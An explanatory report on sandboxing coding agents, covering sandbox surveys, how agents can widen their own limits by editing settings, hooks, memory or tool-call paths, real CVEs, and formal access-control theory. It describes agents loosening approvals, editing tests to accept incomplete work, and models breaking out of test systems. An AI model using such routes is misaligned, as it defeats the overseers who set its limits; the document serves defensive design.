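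Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to reduce this inconvenience. He compared it with four similar products on 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a built-in way to do some ordinary task. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each. Two of the failures concern files directly:

- None of the five sandboxes notified a program in the guest when somebody edited a shared file on the host. Tools that rebuild a project after every edit may therefore miss changes.
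- In Microsandbox and SmolVM, permission bits did not carry over between host and guest. A user who marks a shared file read-only on one side can't assume that the mark exists on the other.

Prasakis designed the tests, judged the results and wrote one of the systems being tested, though he fixed the criteria for passing before he began. He scored the systems on whether they had particular features, and he reports no start-up times or running speeds.

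He chose the tests after an online survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Of the 33 current and former users, only 4 said a sandbox was slow, while 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, 8 had trouble with networking and 7 had trouble with sharing files.

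Prasakis calls the survey informal and its results anecdotal. He recruited people through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He expects sandbox use among developers in general to be lower. But the survey may also undercount sandbox use, because 7 of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient. Some of them were probably running a process sandbox without counting it.

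Dana can reasonably keep using a process sandbox that hides her credential folders while she works on her own code and watches the agent. A VM becomes worth the trouble when the agent runs strangers' code unattended, or needs root access to install and test software. A kernel flaw or a bad installation script could do the most harm in those cases, and a disposable VM contains the damage from either as long as she mounts few of her folders in it.

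### Security software cannot see inside

Many companies install endpoint security software, which watches running programs and the files they open for signs of an attack. The software treats a VM as a single program and can't inspect the processes inside it. When companies evaluating Cowork asked why, Anthropic answered that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps the security software out.

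Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators export event logs, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still said that audit logs did not include Cowork's activity. By October, Anthropic was recording that activity in its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve such records. Security software still cannot monitor sessions that have moved to the cloud, because the work no longer happens on the company's computers.

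The product's logs help reconstruct what an agent did, but the company then depends on the product to record its own agent's actions accurately. Commands in a process sandbox run as ordinary processes on the host, so the company can watch them with its usual monitoring software instead. A company that has to monitor every computer may therefore have good reason to accept the sandbox's weaker boundary, at least for agents whose work its staff can follow.

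## What happens when an agent can write the files that set its own limits?

An agent can get past a limit without breaking it if it can write a file that a program with more authority will later act on. Suppose Dana's agent may write anywhere in /home/dana/project, and the harness keeps its settings in a file there. The kernel lets the agent edit that file because it is in the workspace. If the agent loosens the settings, the harness will build a weaker sandbox when Dana starts the next session, even though the kernel enforced the old one correctly. A virtual machine with the project folder mounted writable has the same problem, because programs on the host read files that the agent changed inside the guest.

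### Four ways an agent's output can become an order

| Kind | Examples | What acts on it later | What the agent could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | .codex/config.toml, lists of permitted commands | the harness, when it starts | a wider sandbox or fewer approval requests |
| Hooks and start-up scripts | .git/hooks, commands that start MCP servers, the shell's start-up file | the harness, Git or the user's shell | a command that runs outside the sandbox |
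| Instructions and memory | CLAUDE.md, skills, saved session history | the model, in a later session | influence over a session with other permissions or another user |
| Values in a tool call | the folder a command should run in, the path of a file to edit | the harness, when it works out what to allow | a boundary in the wrong place |

According to OpenAI, Codex's settings file, config.toml, sets the sandbox mode, the approval policy, who reviews approval requests and which extra folders commands may write to.

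Hooks are useful for ordinary tasks such as running a project's tests before each commit. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. A hook that an attacker adds to the agent settings in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project.

An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md cannot change a sandbox by itself, so adding a line to it gives the agent no new access if the next session has the same permissions as the last. But a hostile instruction can make an attack last longer, since it may stay in the file after the web page that delivered it is gone. The risk is greater if the next session has wider permissions or belongs to a colleague.

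The fourth kind doesn't have to involve a file, because the harness may use a path from the agent's tool call to calculate what the agent is allowed to do.

These kinds overlap. Claude Code's project settings can contain both permissions and hooks. A skill, a package of instructions for a type of task, often also includes scripts.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the general form of this failure. In his story, a company sells time on a shared computer and offers its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler has permission to write to a system folder because it keeps usage statistics there, and the same folder holds the company's billing records. Customers can name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them names the billing file. The customer doesn't have permission to write to that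 file, but the compiler does, so the operating system allows the write and the company loses its billing records.

The compiler is a deputy that acts partly for the company and partly for the customer. The operating system cannot determine whose authority the compiler is supposed to use when it opens a file. Hardy proposed that the customer pass the compiler a handle that carries the right to use the file, much like a file descriptor, instead of just the file's name. The customer could not have obtained a handle for the billing file.

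A harness that calculates a sandbox from a path the agent supplied is a confused deputy in almost exactly Hardy's sense. With settings and hooks, the harness may not read the request until days after it was written to a file, and by then nothing in the file shows whether Dana or her agent wrote it. The failure happens only if the agent can write the content, the program reading it has more authority than the agent, and that program doesn't check where the content came from. A fix can address any of these conditions.

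### Cases in real products

The best-known case involving permission settings is a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. When running as an agent in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, Copilot could edit a settings file in the workspace that could turn off approval requests. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct one, the project's .claude/settings.json file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran as soon as somebody opened the project. An outsider wrote the hook, not the agent, but the mistake was the same, since Claude Code acted on a file that nobody had vouched for. Anthropic fixed all three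 flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before it reads or runs a project's settings.

The best evidence on instructions and memory comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues forged session entries. The agents accepted these entries as the user's messages, without gaining wider permissions. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as more of an agent's state persists between sessions, including product memory, CLAUDE.md files and the working folders of scheduled agents. It recommends checking this material with classifiers at start-up.

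CVE-2025-59532 is a case of the fourth kind. Codex CLI could treat a working folder chosen by the model as the top of the writable area, even if the folder was outside the project. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0 by setting the boundary from the folder where the user started the session. Codex CLI had a related flaw a year later. According to ilsoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*, it was again using a path supplied by the agent to decide write permission, until OpenAI fixed this in version 0.149.0.

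### Read-only settings and NVIDIA's stricter rule

The most direct fix is to stop the agent from writing to the files that set its limits. Codex does this for config.toml and Git's hooks by making their folders read-only, as OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains.

OpenAI's developers protected the .codex folder on macOS to prepare for letting projects carry their own Codex settings, according to a change to the source code. They were right to add the protection first, because a settings folder needs it as soon as a program starts using those settings. Their test ran the real macOS sandbox and confirmed that it blocked writes to the settings file and to a Git hook. The change protected .codex only where the folder already existed, a gap that OpenAI closed in March 2026.

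NVIDIA recommends that an agent be unable to change any of its configuration files, wherever they are, even with the user's approval. The user has to make any change by hand. NVIDIA's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, considers this one of three mandatory controls, along with limits on network access and a block on writes outside the workspace. Codex is more lenient, since a user can approve a change to its protected folders.

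NVIDIA's rule is better for files that control later approvals. If Dana approves a bad command by mistake, the damage is usually limited to that command, but a bad settings change may remove the prompt that would have let her catch the next mistake. The rule adds little work for settings that rarely change, because she only has to open the file in her own editor. The system can distinguish her editor from the agent, even though both run under her account, because only the agent's processes inherit the sandbox.

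Deciding which files count as configuration is much harder. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies source code and is often installed inside the project folder. An agent could change that copy without leaving the workspace. If Dana's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the altered copy runs outside the sandbox. Git might not list the change, because projects often exclude installed packages from version control. OpenAI says the sandbox does not prevent this, and relies on the model's training as a second defence.

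Many other project files work similarly. Somebody will eventually run the tests, the build script and the program itself, perhaps with full access to the laptop. Dana cannot make all of these files read-only if she wants the agent to write code.

For these files, it helps more to limit the permissions of whatever runs them. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor, along with its hooks and everything else it starts, and running these under a separate account where possible. An altered copy of Prettier would then have no more access than the sandbox allows, even if nobody had thought to protect that copy. Dana's own editor would be subject to the same limits, which is inconvenient.

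### Settings that a project file cannot loosen

Harnesses usually read settings from several places, such as an administrator's file, the user's file and the project's file. The effect of a change by the agent depends on how the harness combines them. Let *A*, *U* and *P* be the sets of folders that the three files allow commands to write to. Suppose the agent can edit only the project's file, and has added Dana's home folder to it:

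- *A*, the administrator's file, allows the project, a shared folder and /tmp.
- *U*, Dana's file, allows the project and /tmp.
- *P*, the project's file, allows the project, /tmp and /home/dana.

| How the harness combines them | Writable folders | Can the agent widen its access by editing *P*? |
|---|---|---|
| The project's file replaces the others: *P* | project, /tmp, /home/dana | yes, to anything |
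| It adds the lists together: *A* ∪ *U* ∪ *P* | project, shared folder, /tmp, /home/dana | yes, to anything |
| It keeps only what every file allows: *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *P* | project, /tmp | no |

Under the last rule, the result can never be larger than *A* ∩ *U*, whatever the agent writes in *P*. The agent could remove access that Dana needs, which would be a nuisance, but it could not add any. Landlock gives the same guarantee when a process adds rules to itself. A harness can therefore read a settings file that the agent controls and still enforce its limits, provided it uses the file only to tighten them.

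A harness can safely merge lists of forbidden things, such as blocked sites, because each addition reduces access. Claude Code's list of commands to run outside its sandbox grants access, even though it looks like a list of exceptions, so a developer can weaken a required sandbox by adding to it.

Managed settings keep the upper limit where ordinary users cannot change it. OpenAI (2026) describes two layers of configuration for its own staff. Preferences are in config.toml, while requirements.toml holds controls that administrators enforce and users cannot override. Administrators can also deliver requirements from the cloud or through macOS device management, and can vary them by team. The requirements apply to Codex's desktop app, command-line version and code editor extension.

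In OpenAI's sample files, the requirements limit the choice of sandbox modes and block one website, but config.toml lists the extra writable folders. An organisation has to check that its requirements cover every setting it cares about, because any setting they leave out can still be changed.

A requirements file on the laptop needs the same protection as limits.json, with root owning the file and every folder on its path. The agent must also be unable to change the harness, because an agent that can replace the harness can ignore any settings file.

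Combining permissions safely does not restrict hooks that run outside the sandbox. A hook is a command, and if the harness runs it with Dana's full authority, the list of writable folders does not apply to it. The harness has to either run project hooks inside the sandbox or take hooks only from files the agent cannot write.

### Consent before reading, and paths the harness works out itself

Anthropic fixed the problem with project settings by making the software wait for the user's consent before reading them. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine with the same caution as a request from the internet. Local input can still come from a stranger, as when a user has just downloaded the project.

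Dana's consent covers only what was in the folder when she agreed, so it does not protect her from a hook that her agent adds an hour later if the harness still trusts the folder. Read-only settings prevent that later change but do not help with a hook that was there from the start, so Dana needs both protections. Tools have a similar weakness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after it has been vetted but is still trusted. A harness could guard against changes to both hooks and tools by storing a hash of the approved version outside the agent's reach and asking for approval again when the contents no longer match.

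The prompt also protects Dana only if she judges the folder correctly. It does not show her what the folder's hooks would do, and she may accept out of habit, as people do with other approval dialogs.

The harness should check the values in a tool call against something the agent did not choose, such as the folder where Dana started the session. It must also resolve symbolic links before it compares paths. Suppose the project contains a link named docs that leads to /home/dana/notes, and the agent asks to edit /home/dana/project/docs/plan.txt. That path begins with the project's path, so a simple text comparison would accept it. If the harness follows the link first, it gets /home/dana/notes/plan.txt, which is outside the project, and can refuse the edit.

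The check can still fail if the agent changes the link after the harness resolves it but before the harness opens the file. A kernel sandbox prevents this for the processes inside it, because the kernel resolves the path and applies the restriction in the same request.

### Moving the decision out of the agent's reach

These repairs protect particular files and values. A broader approach keeps the settings, credentials and permission checks in a separate program that the agent's commands cannot modify. Such a program is part of what engineers call the control plane, the part of a system that makes decisions and configures the rest.

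In November 2026, OpenAI described this approach for its persistent agents, which run for long periods. It combines trusted control-plane services with Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, separate identities for agents, and monitoring. A persistent agent needs outside services more than a short session on Dana's laptop does, because it has more time to alter its surroundings and often nobody is watching.

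Anthropic has built a similar separation into Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents unattended. According to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), the agent loop, session history and stored secrets stay outside the sandbox. When a supported request needs a credential, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches it. In the self-hosted version, the session history is in a database on the customer's server, and shell commands run on separate workers. A command in the sandbox therefore has no local transcript to rewrite, unlike the commands in Li and colleagues' experiments.

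Help Net Security points out that the credential protection covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls", so customers should check how an agent reaches any other service. Customers who host the sandbox must also enforce the list of permitted sites in their own firewall, and a mistake in that firewall weakens the limit even if the rest of the system is well separated.

Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes three prototype sandboxes that his company, Prime Radiant, released for use with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. The agent runs normally on the user's Mac but sends its commands to a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders the user has mounted. Willison decided against running the whole agent inside the sandbox, partly to avoid "weird behavior where the agent can modify itself or its direct environment". He also thinks a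 boundary outside the agent is easier to audit.

This works only if the agent has no other route to the Mac. In Willison's example, the user starts Pi with its built-in tools switched off, leaving only the tools that act through the sandbox. If Pi also kept an ordinary shell tool, it could presumably reach its own files. The prototypes also leave open what happens when Dana later uses the project on the Mac. The example mounts the project folder as writable, so a program the agent changed there could still run with all of Dana's permissions.

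According to the documentation for OpenClaw, the general assistant that Pirch and colleagues tested, if one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the shell, putting it in a virtual machine leaves all three inside the same boundary. Pirch and colleagues' results for NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a container, support this. OpenClaw's developers now claim to separate a trusted gateway from the place where commands run, with policy code that fails closed. Pirch and colleagues found no such separation, but they may have tested a different version, so the claim needs an independent test.

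An outside service can still be tricked into misusing its own permissions (the "confused deputy" problem) if it relies on what the agent tells it. Codex's automatic reviewer, for instance, receives the agent's justification for an action. The service is safest when it bases its decisions on facts it can verify itself, such as which user started the session and which file a path resolves to.

### Agents that improve their own instructions

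Write protection can make an agent less useful, because it stops the agent from improving its own instructions and tools. If Dana's agent discovers that the project's tests need a particular database running, recording this saves time in the next session. A script that the agent writes in one session may also be useful in later ones. Under NVIDIA's rule, Dana would have to make any such change to an instruction file or skill herself.

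The gains from a better harness, the software around a model, can be large. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 software repair tasks in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. They also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of tasks with one harness and 2% with another, though with only 50 tasks, that is six solutions against one. Neither result is evidence that an agent needs to change its harness without review.

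Changes to the harness can also affect safety. After its models broke out of isolated test systems in July 2026, OpenAI developed a new evaluation of how often they attack systems outside their assignment. Gertler and colleagues report preliminary results in which the rate could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than with OpenAI's research setup. The figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one evaluation. If harnesses can differ this much, an agent that edits its own harness could undo much of the protection without any change to the model.

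A possible compromise is to let the agent propose changes that take effect only after someone outside the session reviews them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to skills. Each skill has a manifest, a short description of what the skill may do and how thoroughly it has been checked. A trusted person signs the manifest together with the skill's contents. Before a session begins, the harness checks the signature, the signer's authority and the version number, and does not load the skill if any check fails. Once loaded, the skill cannot change until the session ends.

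To add the note about the database to a signed skill, Dana's agent has to request the change. The harness records the request, Dana's decision, and hashes of the skill before and after. If she approves, the edited version counts as a new skill and has to pass verification before the next session, while the current session continues with the old one. If she refuses or never answers, the skill stays the same.

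Metere argues that this also makes human approval more sustainable. By default, a person must approve every irreversible action that an agent takes while using an unverified skill. Once a trusted signer has examined the skill, the harness can allow the actions in its manifest without separate approval each time. One careful review would replace many hurried ones, which could plausibly reduce approval fatigue. Metere sketches a test of the method but does not measure whether people review better this way. He based the design on software that has the same name as his company, Enclawed.

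The rule against changes during a session needs support from the kernel. Metere's harness controls the tool calls that pass through it, but a shell script could change a skill's file without making a separate request. The signature check should catch the change before the next session, but an altered script in the skill might run before then. Mounting the skills folder read-only would prevent the change. The signing key must also be out of the agent's reach, and Metere explicitly excludes attackers who have obtained it.

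Reviewers also have to watch for changes that together weaken an agent's limits. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. They call this "progressive envelope degradation" and note that no single step necessarily shows the full loss of control. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve all three changes. Comparing the current setup with the original makes the overall change easier to see.

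OpenAI's work on ChatGPT's speed suggests that agents can do a lot with instructions that people control. OpenAI reports that its engineers wrote a skill for investigating slowdowns and refined it by testing it on past cases. Agents now use such instructions in an automated system that handled more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the cause in over 600. An engineer reviews each proposed fix. OpenAI did not compare this system with agents that rewrite their own skills, so the results do not show how much improvement the review might delay or prevent.

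The delay matters most for an agent that runs for weeks, because it may have no natural break at which to load a reviewed change. Its operators could schedule restarts, or let it write working notes without review. These notes serve as memory, so a hostile instruction can remain in them, but text in a notes file cannot widen a kernel sandbox. Dana can reasonably let her agent keep notes if every later session that reads them has the same fixed limits and she controls the permission settings and hooks.

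## Can it be proved that an agent will never gain a forbidden permission?

Dana can check what her agent may do today, but it is harder to rule out that a series of permitted steps, each harmless alone, will give the agent a permission she meant to withhold. In 1976, three computer scientists proved that no general method can settle this for every possible set of rules. A proof is still possible for many particular sets of rules, and it is easiest where permissions can only be removed.

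### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of permissions. It has a row for each subject (anything that can hold permissions, such as a user or a process) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Subjects also count as objects, since one process may have rights over another.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes how such a table changes. Each system has a fixed list of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it performs one or more simple operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A command cannot check that a right is absent.

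A small matrix can represent an agent that edits its own settings. The settings file has a row because it records permissions. Harrison and colleagues treated Unix files the same way, storing each file's permission bits in the file's own row.

| | Settings file | Protected folder |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, write | read, write |
| Agent | read, write | read |
| Settings file | | |

Suppose the system has two commands:

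- Edit settings: if a subject may write to a settings file, enter "allow" in that file's cell for any chosen object.
- Start session: if an agent may read a settings file, and the file has "allow" for an object, enter "write" in the agent's cell for that object.

At first, the agent cannot write to the protected folder, and starting a session would not change that. The agent then edits the settings, which the rules permit, and this puts "allow" in the file's cell for the folder. When the harness next starts a session, which the rules also permit, the second command gives the agent write access.

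Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks are not always bad, since Dana leaks a right whenever she shares a file with a colleague. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it. Dana could add the protected folder to the settings herself, so she must remove her own row to learn what the agent could do without her help. If she also reduces the agent's access to the settings file to "read", neither command can run, and the agent can never gain write access to the folder.

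Tripunitara and Li note in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the definition oddly counts a right as leaked even if the subject had it at the start, lost it and got it back. They think Harrison and colleagues most likely meant a right that appears where it did not exist at the start, which is also the case Dana wants to know about.

### Why no algorithm can decide every case

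Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every matrix, list of commands and right, whether the matrix is safe for that right. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary program can. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will eventually reach a chosen final state.

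An access matrix can imitate any such machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject under the head also has a right named after the machine's state, and the last subject has a right called "end". Suppose the machine is in state *q*, with its head on the second of four cells. One of its rules is "in state *q*, on reading X, write Y, move left and change to state *p*". A single command carries out this rule:

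| Subject | Rights over itself before the step | Rights over itself after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, *p* |
| 2 | X, *q* | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

If the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject and transfers the "end" right to it. At most one command can run at any point, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps exactly. The right named after the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every matrix could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

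Looking for a separate algorithm for each system does not help. Harrison and colleagues point out that a matrix can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine, so there is one fixed list of commands for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether it is safe.

The theorem still allows a proof that a particular system is safe, as the small matrix shows. Real computers have limited memory, so a program could in principle search every state a given computer can reach. But Harrison and colleagues show that limiting the number of objects does not make the question easy.

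### Restrictions that make the question decidable

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding safety | What the restriction rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Each command performs one operation | polynomial time for any fixed list of commands; NP-complete if the commands are part of the input | creating a file and recording its owner in one step |
| No command creates subjects or objects | PSPACE-complete | new files, processes and sub-agents |
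| The take-grant model's fixed rules | linear time | any other rule for passing on rights |

Each command in Dana's matrix performs one operation, and neither creates or deletes anything. There are three possible rights (read, write and allow), three subjects and four objects (including the subjects), which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 places for a right. Each useful step fills an empty place, so any possible leak can be reached within 36 steps. A program can find any leak by applying the commands until no new rights appear.

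For one-operation systems in general, the work of checking grows as a polynomial in the size of the matrix if the commands are fixed. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One reason is that checking whether a single command's conditions can be met can require solving a hard problem, such as finding a group of *k* subjects who all have rights over one another.

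Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof that this problem is no harder than NP. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deletions never matter in the search for a leak. But if every cell already contains a right, no command can newly enter that right until another command has deleted it from a cell. Tripunitara and Li supplied a corrected proof, so the result still holds.

If no command can create subjects or objects, an access matrix can simulate only a Turing machine with a fixed-length tape. Deciding whether an agent can gain a forbidden permission is then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it with polynomial memory but probably needs exponential time.

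The ability to create files matters for agents in practice too. Suppose Dana makes the settings file read-only but adds a command that lets the agent create a new settings file that it can read and write. The agent can write "allow" for the protected folder in the new file, and the next session will grant that access. Until March 2026, Codex had a gap of this kind because a command in its sandbox could create a missing settings folder.

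### The take-grant model

The take-grant model lets subjects create any number of objects, but rights can spread in only two ways. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing holds. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject itself holds. Subjects can also give up rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives an algorithm that decides safety in this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

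The algorithm is fast because it examines only how the take and grant rights connect things at the start. UC Davis' *Outline for April 8, 2003* (2003) states the exact condition. An island is a largest possible group of subjects connected to one another by take or grant rights, and a bridge is a suitable chain of these rights between two islands. Something called *x* can obtain a right over *y* if it already has the right, or if all of the following are true:

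- Something already has the right over *y*.
- A subject can take rights from that holder, directly or through a chain of take rights, or is itself the holder.
- A subject can pass rights to *x*, through a grant right that it holds or can reach by taking, or is itself *x*.
- Those two subjects are in the same island, or in islands that a series of bridges connects.

Within an island, rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant connection. Suppose the agent has only the grant right over Dana, so it can give her rights but cannot take any. With her help, it can still get her right to write to limits.json. The agent creates a new object over which it has both take and grant, and gives Dana the grant right over it. Dana gives the object her right to write to limits.json, and the agent takes the right from there.

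This transfer needs Dana's cooperation, and the condition assumes that every subject will cooperate if asked. A "safe" result therefore holds even if every subject helps the agent, but an "unsafe" result may depend on help that a careful person would refuse. The assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds, because a confused deputy can help an agent unintentionally.

### Rules under which permissions can only shrink

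A simple argument avoids the need for an algorithm. Let *R*₀ be the set of all rights in the matrix at the start, and *R*ₙ the set after *n* commands. If no available command can add a right, each step leaves the set the same or makes it smaller:

*R*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *R*ₙ for every *n*, and so *R*ₙ ⊆ *R*₀

By induction, every right that exists later already existed at the start, so Dana would only have to check the starting permissions once, however long the agent runs and whatever it tries.

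The condition must hold in every state the system can reach. In Dana's matrix, the start-session command adds nothing at first and becomes dangerous only after the agent has edited the settings, so checking only the starting state would miss the problem.

A weaker version of the argument works for a single right, even if commands can add other rights. Tripunitara and Li give an example in which users can create files and transfer ownership, but the only command that adds the "read" right requires the subject using it to have that right already. Since no subject has the right at the start, none can ever get it.

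The argument covers new processes if each starts with no more rights than its parent. Landlock, the BSD securelevel and a Linux process's capability bounding set come close to meeting this condition, because an agent cannot loosen any of them once they are in force.

The argument applies to these mechanisms only under two further assumptions. First, the kernel must be correct, because a bug that lets a process escape its restrictions is in effect an extra command that nobody listed. Second, no helper outside the restrictions may act for the agent. A hook that runs with Dana's full permissions, a Docker socket the agent can reach, or Dana typing her password at the agent's request would break this assumption. A proof about Landlock covers only the processes that inherit its rules, so Dana has to find the helpers separately.

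### Biba's integrity rules

A helper can do damage even if the agent's row in the matrix never changes. For example, the harness might act on settings that the agent wrote. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) set out rules against this kind of influence, usually called the Biba model after the report's author, Kenneth Biba.

MITRE wrote the report for the US Air Force, whose existing rules concerned secrecy and prevented information from passing to people with a lower clearance. Biba wanted to prevent sabotage, so his rules reverse the direction. Every subject and object has an integrity level, which reflects how far someone trusts it or how much damage an improper change could cause. Under what MITRE calls the strict integrity policy:

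- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own.
- A subject may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.
- A subject may call on another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

Suppose Dana gives the harness and its settings a high level, and the agent and its workspace a low one. The rules then have these effects:

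| Action | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the settings | yes |
| The agent changes the settings | no |
| The harness writes a file in the workspace | yes |
| The harness reads a settings file from the workspace | no |
| The agent asks the harness to do something | no |

A read-only settings file enforces only the second row. Enforcing the fourth row would have stopped Claude Code from running hooks defined in a project's settings before the user agreed to trust the folder.

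MITRE proved that under these rules no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a lower level to a higher one. Suppose a subject reads object 1 and then writes to object 2. The first rule requires the subject's level to be no higher than object 1's, and the second requires object 2's level to be no higher than the subject's. Object 2's level is therefore no higher than object 1's, and the same reasoning applies to every later link in the chain.

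The strict policy is too restrictive for a coding agent. The rule in the last row of the table forbids tool calls, because every tool call is a request from the agent to the harness. Dana also needs to run the code the agent writes, but if her programs have a high level, they are not allowed to read it. In practice, a trusted person or program has to check the agent's output and raise its level, as when Dana reviews a change and accepts it. The proof does not cover that step, so the protection depends on how reliable the check is.

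MITRE also considered looser policies. The ring policy drops the rule about reading and relies on each trusted program to check the data it reads, which is roughly how most harnesses treat project files. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the lowest object it has read. An agent could start with permission to change trusted files and lose it after reading a web page, which would be a good defence against prompt injection. However, a program can get halfway through a job, lose access to files it needs, and be able to recover only by starting again, behaviour that MITRE called "rather disagreeable".

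### What has been proved of a real kernel

Nobody has proved that Linux enforces its own access rules correctly, and its size makes such a proof impractical. The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does little more than run programs, manage memory and pass messages, and leaves services such as filesystems to ordinary programs. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave as its specification describes.

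In 2011, they added proofs of two properties, integrity and authority confinement, that correspond closely to the questions about the matrix. Integrity means that when the kernel acts for a program, it can change only what the access policy lets that program change. Authority confinement means that a program's permissions stay within the policy as the system runs. The proof of authority confinement is an induction like the one described above, applied to the operations of a real kernel.

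The confinement result requires a suitable policy. If two programs can pass permissions to each other, the policy has to treat them as one subject, much like the members of an island in the take-grant model. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that no device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. They do not show whether the policy is a good one. If the policy lets an agent write to its own settings file, a correct kernel will still allow the change.

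seL4 does not run on Dana's laptop, and it would not run her compiler or editor without a great deal of work. A more practical arrangement might use a small verified kernel to separate virtual machines, with Linux and the agent inside one of them. The proof would then limit what that machine could change outside itself, but would not protect any file she shared with it.

### Tools that an agent writes for itself

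An agent that writes new tools seems to break the condition that no command can add a right, because each tool is a new command. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, present a harness meant to make this safe. It aims to let an agent gain capabilities without gaining authority. L3M is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can write both a program and a mathematical proof about it that the computer checks.

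A person gives the first agent a grant, a list of permissions such as access to one folder or certain websites. When a session starts, L3M creates a token for each of them. Code that reads a file or opens a network connection has to supply the matching token, and code that tries to make its own token does not compile. An agent can write a tool in Lean, which becomes available the next time the agent starts if it passes these checks:

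- The tool must be a single expression without features that could run code while the compiler is still examining it. It may use only approved building blocks, which exclude any means of creating a token.
- Its type, the formal description that the compiler checks, must list the kinds of access it uses.
- The agent's existing tokens must cover everything on that list.

In one example, an agent writes a tool that counts the TODO comments in a project. The tool lists only file reading, so a version that also fetched a web page would fail the check.

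Several of the guarantees are theorems about the code that runs. When a sub-agent starts, L3M never gives it a larger grant than its parent's. No agent can issue a grant to itself, and L3M creates only tokens that the grant justifies. The attempt to extend this to a whole family of agents showed that even a direct sub-agent's grant can exceed the first agent's recorded grant, because the sub-agent also gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's record does not list. An informal argument could easily have missed this. The theorem that Eisenach and colleagues proved allows for this extra access but does not cover permissions that a person adds later.

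The claim about agent-written tools has weaker support. The theorem establishes that every building block an accepted tool names directly is on the approved list. Eisenach and colleagues also argue that a malicious tool cannot gain access while L3M loads or runs it. They support this larger claim with tests but say they have not proved it. A build check prevents tools from forging tokens, but this is also unproved. L3M also relies on the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler and programs such as Git, so its guarantees, like Landlock's, assume that the kernel is correct. If a person grants a shell without a sandbox, the guarantees do not apply to that shell.

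The restrictions lowered the agent's success rate on programming tasks. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks. It solved 27.0% of them at least once using L3M without a shell, 41.7% using L3M with a shell, and 59.5% using Claude Code with permission checks off. They had not yet tuned L3M, which may explain some of the gap to Claude Code. Letting the agent write its own tools raised the result without a shell from 24.3% to 27.0%, which is one more task.

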